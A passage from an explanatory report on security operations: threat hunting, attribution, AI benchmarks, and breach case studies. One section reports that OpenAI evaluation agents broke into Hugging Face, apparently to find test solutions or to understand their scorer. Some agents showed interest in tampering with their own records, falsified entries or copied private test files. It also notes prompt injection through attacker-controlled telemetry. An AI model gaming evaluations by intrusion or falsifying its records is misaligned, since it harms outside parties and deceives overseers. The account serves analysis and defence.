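Software can trace a chain of commands more easily than it can determine their purpose. In the live exercise, HOLMES raised false alarms about administrators who had logged in from outside addresses. It had traced their commands correctly, but an attacker with a stolen administrator's password could have produced the same chain. Milajerdi and colleagues suggest that HOLMES stop treating activity as untrusted when it follows a successful login. This would remove the false alarms, but it would also help an attacker who had guessed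 a password, as the cryptocurrency miner's owner had.

One of the attacks that Hassan and colleagues staged for NoDoze shows the same difficulty with an insider. An employee of an app developer runs a script that collects unreleased designs, compresses them and uploads them to an outside server. The script also starts spurious processes to distract the analysts with false alerts. NoDoze ranks the theft above the distractions because nobody in the company has done anything like it before. But if the marketing department had asked the employee to send the designs to a printing company for the first time, copying and uploading them could have looked just as rare, and the analyst would have had to ask the marketing department whether it had made the request.

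In the laptop case, the graph ends with an archive of supplier records. The intruder might want to sell the list, impersonate a supplier or change the bank details for the next payment. If the playbook isolates the laptop at 9:13, he never carries out his plan, so the graph contains no arrow for it.

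## What does a threat hunter do that a detection rule cannot?

Threat hunting is the search for intrusions that have triggered no alert. Software that joins alerts cannot help with a machine that raised none, like the colleague's laptop, so a person has to look for it. MITRE calls hunting one of the best ways to find attackers who evade routine detection, and suggests adding it once a center's incident response is mature.

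A threat hunter can use the result of one test to choose the next, whereas a detection rule applies one fixed test to every event.

### From a suspicion to a new rule

Hunts usually start from a hypothesis, a testable statement about what an attacker may be doing. It may come from intelligence about attackers who have targeted other companies, from local knowledge (an administrator mentions a password that nobody has changed for years), or from an anomaly in the data.

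In *Hypothesis-Driven Hunting with the PEAK Framework*, Bianco recommends narrowing a topic until it is testable. For example, a hunter might narrow "data theft", which is too broad, to "someone is stealing financial data through DNS tunneling". Tunneling hides data in the lookups that computers make to find internet addresses, so the hunter knows to examine those lookups. The hunter then writes down the actor (if known), the behavior, the part of the network where it should occur, and the evidence it should leave. Here, that evidence would be unusually large or frequent lookups from the finance department's machines.

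Hunters run the queries and revise the hypothesis when the results don't fit it. Bianco wants them to escalate a likely attack immediately rather than finish the hunt first. Afterwards they document what they found, including gaps in the logs, and turn the result into a detection rule if they can.

Three published frameworks differ mainly in where a hunt may start and how much work they include besides the queries:

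- Sqrrl, a security company, published its model in 2015. According to Splunk's *PEAK Threat Hunting Framework*, it is a loop of four stages: create a hypothesis, investigate, uncover new patterns, and use them to improve automated detection.
- TaHiTI, from the Dutch Payments Association, followed in 2018. It kept the hypotheses, brought threat intelligence into the process, and added hunts that start from the data without a hypothesis.
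- Splunk's PEAK adds baseline hunts, which establish what is normal, and hunts that use a statistical model to find leads. It also treats preparation and follow-up as full phases of the work.

Bianco contributed to all three frameworks. TechTarget's *Splunk details Sqrrl 'screw-ups' that hampered threat hunting* reports his view that Sqrrl ignored planning, offered little on outcomes, and relied too much on hypotheses. His criticism draws on long experience, not on a comparison of how many intrusions hunters find with each framework.

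Many threat hunting teams do not closely follow any published process. For *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes*, Maxam and Davis (2024) interviewed 11 hunters associated with the US Department of Homeland Security and found that their processes varied and did not match the published ones. In the *SANS 2025 Threat Hunting Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 46% of organizations had formally defined methods and 38% had ad hoc ones.

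### A service account outside its normal hours

A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. Suppose a company's backup program uses one to copy the file servers every night between 1:00 and 3:00. The account can read nearly everything, and no employee would notice a strange login on it. A hunter learns that its password is four years old and starts with the hypothesis that an intruder is using the account outside its normal hours.

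If that is true, the login records should show the account in use before 1:00 or after 3:00. The SIEM holds 90 days of these records. The numbers below are invented.

| Query in plain words | Result | Innocent explanations | Hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the account log in outside 1:00–3:00? | 41 logins | Late backups, a wrong clock, an administrator restoring files | Unchanged |
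| Which machine did each login come from? | 36 from the backup server, on nights when its own log shows a late finish; 5 from other machines | Restores | Someone is using the account from a machine that does not run backups |
| Do the 5 match requests to restore files? | 3 do; the other 2 came from one finance laptop | A restore that nobody recorded | Someone on that laptop has the password |
| Did the laptop use the account at any other time? | 6 more logins, all between 1:00 and 3:00 | A forgotten backup test that runs on a schedule | An intruder is using the account from the laptop, mostly during its normal hours |
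| What ran on the laptop before each login, and what did the account open? | A remote-access program that the company does not use; folders of supplier contracts | Work by an outside contractor | Probable intrusion |

The hunter calls the backup administrator and the laptop's owner. Neither knows of a test or a contractor, so the hunter passes the case to the incident responders.

To write the fourth query, which found most of the intruder's activity, the hunter had to stop looking only at logins outside normal hours. Six of the eight suspicious logins took place during normal hours. A rule based on the original hypothesis would have flagged 41 logins in 90 days, only two of them the intruder's. A rule that flags the account on any machine except the backup server would have flagged 11, including all eight of the intruder's. The company could prevent the other three alerts by making administrators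 restore files from one approved machine.

The better rule would still miss an intruder who controlled the backup server itself, because he would pass both tests. Some of the 36 late logins could be his if he had also altered that server's log. Bianco advises hunters to keep a list of such ideas for later hunts instead of investigating them all at once.

### How much an empty search should lower belief

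Suppose the queries had found nothing suspicious. Bianco gives the example of a hunter who decides to search for three days and then conclude that the activity is "probably not happening". This time limit caps the effort spent on the hunt, but how much the hunter should trust the conclusion depends on whether the search could have detected the activity. Three days of searching incomplete records may justify little confidence.

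Say the hunter began with a 20% belief that an intruder was present and had left traces on one machine, which could be any machine in the company. The telemetry covers 60% of machines, and the search never misses a trace on those. If there is an intruder, the search will still come back empty 40% of the time. Bayes' theorem gives:

P(intruder | empty search) = (0.20 × 0.40) ÷ (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 9%

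Finding nothing cuts the hunter's suspicion by about half. Repeating the search would not lower it further, because the remaining suspicion is all about machines the hunter cannot see. Installing EDR on some of those machines would help more.

The answer also depends on how the intruder behaves and how good the search is:

| Assumption | Belief after an empty search, starting from 20% |
|---|---|
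| Traces on one random machine, perfect search | 9% |
| The search finds only 80% of traces on covered machines | 12% |
| The intruder has an 80% chance of being on an uncovered machine | 17% |
| Traces on three machines, each independently random | 2% |

A hunter has more chances to find an intruder who has to move between machines. But an intruder who knows which machines lack EDR can hide on them, so a search that finds nothing can be almost no evidence that the network is clean. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that closes an alert because its searches found nothing.

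### Which parts of a hunt can have limits?

Running the queries is easy to bound. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) presents a design for a query broker, software that stands between an AI system and a company's telemetry. The AI proposes a query, and the broker checks it against approved templates, runs it with read-only access and limits on time and rows, and logs the result. Sensitive hunts need a person's approval. The broker passes all four tests for a bounded component used in the laptop case.

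De La Cruz and colleagues point out that even a read-only query can expose private data, run up costs or lead to a wrong interpretation. Attackers also control some of the text in telemetry, such as file names and command lines, and could use it to give an AI system instructions. The broker is a design, and its designers do not claim to have shown that it works in production.

Choosing the hypothesis is much harder to specify. *Fuzzy to Clear* (2024), a study of how hunters think, describes this work as often manual and reliant on knowledge and expertise. A company cannot list every hypothesis worth testing, because the list would have to include attack methods that nobody has thought of. Deciding when to stop is also hard to specify. In a question-and-answer session for its users, Splunk advised only that experience helps hunters know when to abandon a lead.

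A manager could give the hunt a clear end by ordering someone to check, within two hours, whether the backup account had logged in outside its normal hours. The hunter would report five unusual logins, three of them explained, but might never look beyond them. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), which tests language models on 30 hunting tasks, acknowledges that strictly following its own standard procedures can also limit flexibility against new threats.

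### Do hunts find intrusions?

In Lemon's survey, hunters said the threat they found most often was business email compromise, in which a criminal uses a real or imitated business mailbox for fraud, as in the printing firm's case. They also reported finding ransomware and state-sponsored attackers.

The survey is weak evidence of how much hunting adds, because it had a commercial sponsor and the organizations judged their own work. Only 51% formally measured whether their hunting succeeded, down from 64% a year earlier. When asked how much hunting had changed their overall security, 29% of respondents reported an improvement of 25%, 12% reported no change, and 4% said it had made security at least 50% worse. It is unclear what a 25% improvement in security means. These figures measure satisfaction, although Lemon calls them "powerful statistics". A better measure would be how many intrusions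 hunts found that alerts had missed, and how many hours the hunts took.

Even that count would leave out intrusions that both missed. Managers cannot easily judge a hunter by results either, since a skilled hunter in a clean network finds no intruders. Maxam and Davis's interviewees said that assessing a hunter's expertise was one of their two most common difficulties.

Splunk's *Key Threat Hunting Deliverables with PEAK* lists uncovering unknown threats as one of many ways to show the value of hunting. A hunt that exposes missing logs or a misconfigured server is also useful, but a team that counts every such discovery as a success will rarely record a failure. SANS still asks "How do you prove threat hunting works?" in its announcement of an event on its 2027 survey.

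### AI systems that propose or run hunts

Researchers can test AI hunters more strictly by hiding a known attack and checking whether the system finds it. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI systems do better when given a starting point.

*Evidence-Grounded Retrieval for Investigation Hunt Lead Generation from CTI Reports* (Prakash, Nour and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reads a report about an attacker and proposes hunts suited to the defender's own machines. The researchers scored its proposals by F1, which combines the share of proposals that match an expert's list with the share of that list the system proposes. The average F1 across three language models was 0.85, compared with 0.44 for a simpler retrieval method.

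That average includes a perfect score for one model, but the expert had started the list from that model's output. The two other models scored 0.78 and 0.76, up from 0.22 and 0.26 without the system. When an expert graded their proposals directly, the gain was only about three points out of 100. Prakash and colleagues used four reports on one hacking group and did not test the system in a working SOC, so the results show that the proposals resembled an expert's but not whether they would lead hunters to an attacker.

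*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent Microsoft has deployed to investigate existing incidents. The agent collects related telemetry and forms competing explanations, including harmless administrative work. It searches for evidence for and against each one, and after two rounds it either raises a new alert or raises none. Customers graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% correct. Many of the errors involved administrators whose work resembled an attack, as the restores did in the backup hunt.

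Customers could not grade the attacks that the agent missed. To estimate how much it missed, the researchers took ten complex incidents, removed all the alerts from one phase of each attack, and had the agent search for the missing activity. With the newer of two models, the agent recovered about 66% of it on average, and 97% of its alerts were correct. A version that judged each record separately, without forming hypotheses, recovered 44%, and only 64% of its alerts were correct. This is good evidence that hypotheses help, although it comes from Microsoft's own staff and only ten incidents.

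The agent also had an average of ten other alerts per incident to guide it. It gathers all its telemetry before it begins to reason, so it cannot go back for new records after a surprising result, the way the hunter did with the finance laptop. Freitas and Gharib suggest combining the two stages in future systems.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) gives AI agents a specific question and some background on an attack, then lets them search 57 tables of logs. The best model scored an average of 0.606 out of 1.

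Without such help, results were far worse. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave models between 75,000 and 135,000 Windows log records per hunt and asked them to find the exact time of every malicious event. The best of the five models it describes, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. None reached the passing mark of half the events for every ATT&CK tactic. Each hunt allowed only 50 queries, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*.

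MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* notes that Simbian, the company behind the test, sells an autonomous SOC platform. Simbian therefore benefits if models look poor on their own. SecurityBrief quotes its claim that its own system is 95% accurate at customers' sites, but that figure is not comparable with the 3.8%. Newer models may do better than those from April 2026.

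In a real hunt, a hunter who found two of the intruder's eight logins would escalate the case and leave the incident responders to find the rest, but the benchmark would count six misses. Chona and colleagues also took the benchmark's correct answers from Sigma rules, which are detection rules in a widely shared format, so a model would get no credit for flagging malicious activity that no rule describes.

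## How do defenders work out who is attacking and why?

The hunter who found an intruder using the backup account gave the incident responders a list of logins, a remote-access program and some folders of supplier contracts. The responders may try to use these to infer what the intruder will do next, what he wants and who he is. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The responders may be fairly sure that he will log in again tonight from the same laptop, yet have no idea whether he means to sell the contracts or impersonate a supplier. Threat intelligence is the information about attackers that defenders collect and analyze to answer such questions. Attribution is the narrower task of establishing who is responsible.

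### Traces that are hard to change

An indicator is a trace that suggests an attacker's presence, such as the address of a server they have used. In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), Bianco ranked six kinds of indicator by how hard each is for an attacker to change once defenders detect it.

| Kind of indicator | Example in the backup case | Trouble for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| File hash, a number computed from a file's contents | The hash of the remote-access program | Trivial |
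| Internet address | The server that the program contacts | Easy |
| Domain name | The name of that server | Simple |
| Traces on machines and networks | The folder in which the program always unpacks itself | Annoying |
| Tool | The program itself | Challenging |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Using service accounts during their normal hours | Tough |

Changing one byte of a malicious program gives it a new hash, so a rule that matches the old hash will miss the altered version. An intruder's habits last longer, so they better predict what the intruder will do next. Bianco's ranking of indicators by how hard they are to change is based on his experience rather than on measurements, and it concerns detection. An indicator that is hard to change may still be easy for somebody else to copy, which makes it less reliable for attribution.

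*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) relates the traces to each other. It describes each malicious event as an adversary using a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. Analysts also record details such as the time, the result and their confidence in each of these four features. In the backup case, the capability includes the stolen password, the infrastructure includes the server behind the remote-access program, and the victim is the company. The adversary is unknown, which is often the case when an analyst starts.

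Analysts fill gaps in what they know about an attack by pivoting, or using one known feature to find others. For example, the address of the attacker's server might appear in the logs of two other companies in the same trade, one of which might have kept the e-mail the intruder used to get in. Analysts then arrange related events in order as a thread and use any missing steps to decide where to search. They can also group threads that share features and probably have a common adversary. This grouping takes judgment, because an analyst who gives too much weight to addresses could mistake two gangs that rent the same server for one.

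The Diamond Model distinguishes the adversary operator, who carries out the intrusion, from the adversary customer, who benefits from it. A hired operator may not know why the customer wants a victim's supplier contracts. To infer the customer's purpose, analysts consider what the victim has that an adversary might need, and whether other victims have it too.

### Testing one explanation against another

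In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), former CIA analyst Richards Heuer described a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list every reasonable explanation before they weigh the evidence. They then build a matrix with the explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item fits each explanation. They keep the explanation with the least evidence against it, then check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or planted.

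The method discourages analysts from counting evidence that fits every explanation equally well. A thief, a spy and a fraudster are equally likely to open a folder of contracts, so an opened folder should not change the analyst's view of which one is present. An altered bank account number would make a fraudster more likely.

Tests on working analysts have been less encouraging than the theory. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami asked 50 intelligence analysts to estimate probabilities. One group used Heuer's method, which it had just learned, and the other used any approach it liked. The trained group judged the usefulness of information better but was slightly less accurate overall. Correcting each analyst's probabilities so they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. The task was artificial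 and did not concern computer intrusions, but the result suggests that a manager may gain more from several independent estimates than from one analyst's careful matrix.

### One stolen password, two responses

Suppose an alert shows that someone has stolen an administrator's password, and responders have found one machine where the attacker is using it. If the attacker is preparing ransomware, which encrypts files to demand payment, every server may be locked within hours. The responders should isolate the machine and disable the account at once, even though they don't yet know how the attacker got in.

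If the attacker is a spy who has been in the network for months, he probably has other passwords and controls other machines. Disabling the compromised account would warn him, and he could change his tools and continue from a foothold that nobody has found. The responders may do better to quietly find as many of his footholds as they can, then remove them all at the same time. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity*, a 2020 advisory from the cybersecurity agencies of five countries, lists resetting passwords or blocking the attacker's servers too early among responders' common mistakes.

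The responders have to choose before they are certain. Say that waiting would cost $5 million if the intruder is preparing ransomware, while acting at once would cost an extra $250,000 if he is a spy, because the investigators would have to find him again. With p as the probability of ransomware, immediate isolation is the cheaper choice when:

p × $5,000,000 > (1 − p) × $250,000

That holds whenever p is above about 5%. A weapons manufacturer might put the cost of losing track of a spy at $5 million as well, which would raise the threshold to 50%. Responders also have an option the formula leaves out, which is to disconnect the backups while they watch the intruder. This limits what ransomware could destroy and so reduces the expected loss from waiting. Spies also do harm during the wait.

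Responders can make this decision without knowing the intruder's name. Deleted backups suggest ransomware, and months of quiet searches through engineers' mailboxes suggest espionage, whoever is responsible. A name can help responders predict the intruder's behavior if other victims have documented the same group. It becomes necessary when someone wants to prosecute, retaliate or pay a ransom, since paying a group under sanctions can be illegal.

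### The planted evidence in Olympic Destroyer

During the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018, malware disabled computers that the organizers depended on. The official website and the Wi-Fi failed, and some visitors could not print their tickets. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer. Some soon saw North Korean methods in its code, some saw fragments associated with Chinese groups, and others noticed similarities to earlier Russian attacks.

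The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record, called the Rich header, of the components used to build a program. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping part matched one from an earlier Lazarus program. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, compared the header with the rest of the file and reported in *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* (2018) that the header described older tools than those that had produced the code. Somebody had copied it from Lazarus, presumably to mislead investigators.

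The possibility of forgery can greatly weaken such a clue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of real Lazarus programs carry this header and only 0.1% of unrelated programs do. Finding the header then multiplies the odds that Lazarus is responsible by 600. If there is also a 10% chance that any other attacker would plant the header, finding it multiplies the odds by only about six. Further clues from the same file add little, because a forger who copied one could have copied them all.

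Rid and Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), argue that attribution requires work on three levels, with the findings on each one guiding the others:

- Technical work asks how the attack happened, from evidence such as code, logs and timestamps.
- Operational work asks what the attack was. It examines the preparation, the resources and local knowledge it needed, and how it fits with the attacker's other activities.
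- Strategic work asks who is responsible, what they wanted and what the attack means politically.

Attribution is a matter of degree. How far investigators can reduce uncertainty depends on their skill, their time and the attacker's mistakes. A government decides how much certainty it needs partly by what is at stake.

The header was technical evidence, but the preparations for the attack provided more useful evidence. *The Untold Story of the 2018 Olympics Cyberattack* (Greenberg, 2019) describes how Michael Matonis, a researcher at the security company FireEye, set aside the wiping program and studied the infected documents the attackers had sent beforehand. He followed the servers behind them to other victims and eventually to a domain that attackers had used against American state election systems in 2016. In the Diamond Model, this is a pivot on infrastructure. On the strategic level,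 Russia had a motive because the Olympic authorities had banned its team over doping. Motive alone is weak evidence, since a good forger chooses a suspect who has one, and North Korea could easily seem to have a motive for attacking South Korea.

In October 2020, the US Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, with this attack and others. No court has tried the case. The charges came more than two and a half years after the ceremony, long after the organizers had rebuilt their systems without knowing who had attacked them.

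### How well AI models do at attribution

Most tests of AI models give them finished reports rather than raw evidence. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) removed the attackers' names from 50 published reports and asked models who was responsible. The best models named the correct group about half the time. GPT-4 scored above 80% when the researchers also accepted closely related groups as plausible answers. In *CyberSOCEval* (2025), Meta and the security company CrowdStrike asked models to reason about threat intelligence reports, and the best answered only about half the questions correctly. Longer reasoning improved scores on this test less than it does in mathematics or programming.

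Both tests predate the strongest current models, which may score higher, but higher scores would not show that a model can attribute a new attack. CTIBench took its correct answers from published attributions, so a model could do well by remembering a report or by repeating its writer's mistake. The report's writer has also already picked out the relevant clues, which was the hard part in the Olympic case. A fairer test would give a model the raw evidence from an intrusion with planted clues and score the confidence it placed in each suspect.

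### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, its monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security records, connected several signals and flagged an intrusion. According to *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary by the software company ZenML, the system did not rate the danger high enough to call the staff on duty, which delayed the defenders. Once the staff responded, they shut down the service the intruder had entered through and cut off its network access.

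Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described many thousands of actions by an autonomous system of AI agents, probably built on a tool for security research. When it came out on July 16, three days after the last recorded action, the company did not know which model was behind the agents and gave no motive. But it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and checked that nobody had altered its published software. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that longer-term remedies, such as credentials that expire quickly and grant few rights, also do not depend on whether the operator is a person or a model.

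The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in exploiting software flaws. In its technical report, OpenAI recounts how the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same incident. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool reported unusual requests inside OpenAI's research systems, and nothing yet tied them to Hugging Face. The connection emerged on July 20 in three steps:

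1. OpenAI's responders examined files from an account at an outside company that the agents had used for storage, and found credentials for Hugging Face among them.
2. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response.
3. Hugging Face reported that the same storage account, and the name of one of OpenAI's own servers, had appeared in its investigation.

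The credentials alone could have been a coincidence, since two unrelated attackers can steal the same password. The shared account and server name made coincidence much less likely. OpenAI also had the attackers' records and publicly acknowledged responsibility the next day, whereas the investigators of Olympic Destroyer had neither such records nor a public admission.

Knowing who ran the agents was not enough to predict what the agents would do. On June 27, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious scanning inside the research network to an ExploitGym evaluation. The staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it.

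Identifying the agents did not settle who was responsible. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part. In the Diamond Model's terms, the agents were the operators, but if their actions were unintended, as OpenAI says, no customer ordered the attack. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Bruce Schneier asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under its computer crime law, and suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state's attorney general sued the company in November 2026, alleging inadequate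 testing and safeguards. No court has tested the allegations.

### What the agents were after

Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, many of which they first had to decode. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology company noze, says a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the investigators found after decoding. Commercial AI models refused much of this work because it involved real attack code, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model, which it could run on its own machines. It estimated that the work took hours instead of days.

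On July 27, Hugging Face published its inference, which Schneier quotes, that the agent seemed to have concluded that the platform might hold the solutions to its test and to have broken in to steal them. The only customer content it had opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, also pointed to the agent's caution. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud services was a simulation that changed nothing.

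A month later, METR reached a different conclusion. It judged that the agents' main motive was to understand how the test was scored, and that stealing answers mattered less. Many of them had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they had already worked out how to produce the code that was supposed to prove success. They believed, however, that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the code in the intended way. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. Heuer's matrix makes it easier to see why the two investigations differed:

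| Evidence | Espionage | Sabotage | Stealing solutions | Understanding the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents collected credentials for many internal services | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Destructive cloud commands were only simulations | Fits | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| The only customer datasets opened concerned the tests | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
| Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution | No bearing | No bearing | Fits poorly | Fits |

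Hugging Face could observe the first three kinds of evidence, which make espionage and sabotage unlikely but do not distinguish between the last two explanations. The fourth kind came from inside OpenAI. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. The agents were trying to get around a check that they believed OpenAI had set up, but it had not. Hugging Face could not have learned from its own servers that this belief was false.

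METR's judgment is the better supported of the two, but it has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information, and they could not run the main model themselves. They had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In one automated count, at least 20% of the agents in the transcripts had shown interest in tampering with their own records, compared with about 50% in earlier counts that used looser criteria. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries, although those that METR found were small tests. Hundreds of agents also may not have shared one purpose, and some did copy private test files.

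For Hugging Face, it made little difference whether the agents were mainly looking for solutions or trying to satisfy a scorer they misunderstood. In both cases they were looking for material about the tests, and the company had to replace the same credentials. The difference matters more to OpenAI. If the agents were mainly looking for solutions, OpenAI could have given them less reason to attack by keeping solutions off public platforms. If they were trying to satisfy the scorer, they might attack any system that seems likely to hold information about it, so OpenAI would also need to remove impossible tasks and change how it trains models to respond when they cannot succeed.

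## Why have breaches continued after alerts fired?

At Hugging Face, a low danger rating delayed the response to an intrusion that the company's software had already detected. In several earlier breaches, too, security tools detected the attackers days or weeks before the worst damage. Five questions help to establish what went wrong afterwards:

1. Did a tool raise an alert?
2. Did anyone see it?
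3. Did they classify it correctly?
4. Did they connect it to other evidence?
5. Did someone with authority act?

A single "no" can let an attack continue, although a later alert may give defenders another chance.

### An unread alert at a US agency

In 2024, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, helped a large, unnamed federal agency respond to a breach (CISA 2025). On July 11, attackers had entered one of the agency's internet-facing servers through a flaw in GeoServer, a program for publishing map data. The flaw had been public for 11 days. On July 15, the agency's EDR detected Stowaway, a tool that relays an attacker's traffic through one machine to others. Nobody noticed the alert, because the agency did not review its EDR alerts continuously.

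The attackers broke into a second GeoServer on July 24 through the same flaw. They also reached a web server, which had no EDR, and a database server. On July 31, 16 days after the missed alert, the EDR flagged a suspicious file on the database server and raised more alerts as the attackers tried other ways to transfer it. This time the SOC contained the server, began investigating and asked CISA for help.

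The agency's response plan then caused further delay. It had no procedure for bringing in outsiders, and nobody had tested it for a long time. The agency could not give CISA remote access to its SIEM, so CISA's analysts could not review all the logs at first. They also could not install their own EDR software until a change control board approved it. Such boards are useful in normal times because they keep untested software off important servers. CISA thinks a rehearsal would have revealed these obstacles beforehand.

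### Capita's 58 hours

Capita administers pensions and provides other services for hundreds of organizations. In March 2023, attackers stole data about 6.6 million people from it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, later fined the company £14 million. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), the first alert came within ten minutes of an employee's accidental download of a malicious file. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives this timeline:

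| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| March 22, 8:00 | EDR raises an alert with the second-highest of four priorities | – |
| March 22, about 8:50 | The SOC receives a further alert about a missed deadline | Under 1 hour |
| March 22, 12:21 | The attacker logs in with an administrator account that has power over much of the network | 4 hours |
| March 23, 13:06 | EDR detects malware extracting passwords from the laptop's browsers | 29 hours |
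| March 24, 18:07 | The SOC isolates the laptop | 58 hours |
| March 28 | Capita takes three other suspicious devices offline | 6 days |
| March 29, 17:26 | The theft of data begins | 7 days |
| March 31, from 0:22 | The attacker deploys ransomware and resets the passwords of 59,359 accounts | 9 days |

Capita aimed to respond to 95% of high-priority alerts within an hour, but the ICO found that its SOC had responded that quickly to fewer than 30% of them in every month since November. Capita said the SOC had been dealing with far more alerts than usual. The daily number of high-priority alerts had doubled in March, but the SOC had done even worse in December and January, when there were fewer alerts. No highest-priority alert was open on March 22 to distract the staff. The SOC often had only one analyst per shift, while the ICO considered three typical for a company of Capita's size.

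Capita objected that the one-hour target was an ambitious internal goal rather than a legal duty. The ICO replied that it had to assess how Capita's security measures worked in practice. It also found that the 16 comparable services it reviewed promised a response within 15 minutes to four hours.

The two sides also disagreed about what happened on the first morning. Capita said its EDR had stopped the malicious process immediately, and that the SOC, which could not disconnect the laptop itself, had raised a ticket to have it removed. If so, the alert did not go entirely unnoticed, and the main delay came from finding someone who could act. The ICO pointed out that Capita had not mentioned the automatic stop in its earlier answers. Either way, the process had run long enough to install QakBot, which steals passwords, and Cobalt Strike, which lets an attacker control a machine remotely.

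The ICO argued that the alert should have risen to the highest priority once these two programs appeared. Capita had not recognized the downloaded file as part of QakBot. It escalated the alert on March 24 because of the password theft that its EDR had detected 29 hours earlier.

In the ICO's view, isolating the laptop within an hour, or at least within four, would probably have contained the attacker and prevented the theft. This is plausible because the attacker took over four hours to obtain the administrator account. But the ICO reached this view on the balance of probabilities, and no court has tested it because Capita admitted the infringements in a settlement and agreed not to appeal.

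### Alerts that looked like false alarms

Capita's alert was hard to misunderstand because it included the phrases "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation" and directed the analyst to a specific playbook. The American retailer Target received a much vaguer warning in 2013. The Senate Commerce Committee majority staff's report, *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), relies on press reports and published expert analyses, so its details are less certain than the ICO's.

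Attackers entered Target's network on November 12, reportedly with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They installed malware on payment terminals to copy customers' card details. Around November 28, Target's Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behavior on an internal server. Two days later, the attackers installed software to send the card data out of the network, and a second security product, FireEye, raised an urgent alert about the same server. FireEye raised more alerts when the attackers installed new versions around midnight on December 2, the day the first data left the network. The US Justice Department told Target about the breach on December 12. The attackers had taken details of about 40 million cards and personal information on up to 70 million people.

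The Daily Dot, summarizing an investigation by Bloomberg Businessweek, reports that FireEye's alerts went to Target's SOC in Minneapolis, and that the company found them in its logs only after the government's call. It is unclear what the analysts thought of the alerts. FireEye had labeled the malware "malware.binary", which gave the analysts little information, and the Senate staff suggest that they may have taken the alerts for false positives if the system raised alarms often. FireEye could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not allowed it to.

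A mistaken dismissal is better documented at 3CX, which makes business phone software. In March 2023, attackers inserted malicious code into the company's desktop program, which customers received as an update. The security company SentinelOne (2023) saw detections rise sharply from March 22 and says its software quarantined the installers by default. The same day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether anyone else was seeing the alerts, according to TNN Support's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious*, a repost of an Ars Technica article.

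3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later told The Register that his team had checked the program on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products (Vumetric, *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive*, 2023). The scan found nothing, so the team decided that SentinelOne was wrong. A second check a few days later gave the same result. On March 29, another security company, CrowdStrike (2023), saw the genuine, digitally signed program contacting the attackers' servers. Galea said 3CX could understand the extent of the breach only after CrowdStrike gave it full details.

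The VirusTotal check was weak evidence because antivirus scanners may not recognize new malware inside a trusted program. Suppose, for illustration, that VirusTotal clears 99% of harmless programs and 90% of newly compromised ones. A clean result would then lower the estimated chance of compromise from 10% to only about 9%, and repeating the scan would add almost nothing. SentinelOne had reacted to the program's behavior, so 3CX would have learned more by running the program and watching what it did.

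### Four warnings in Ireland

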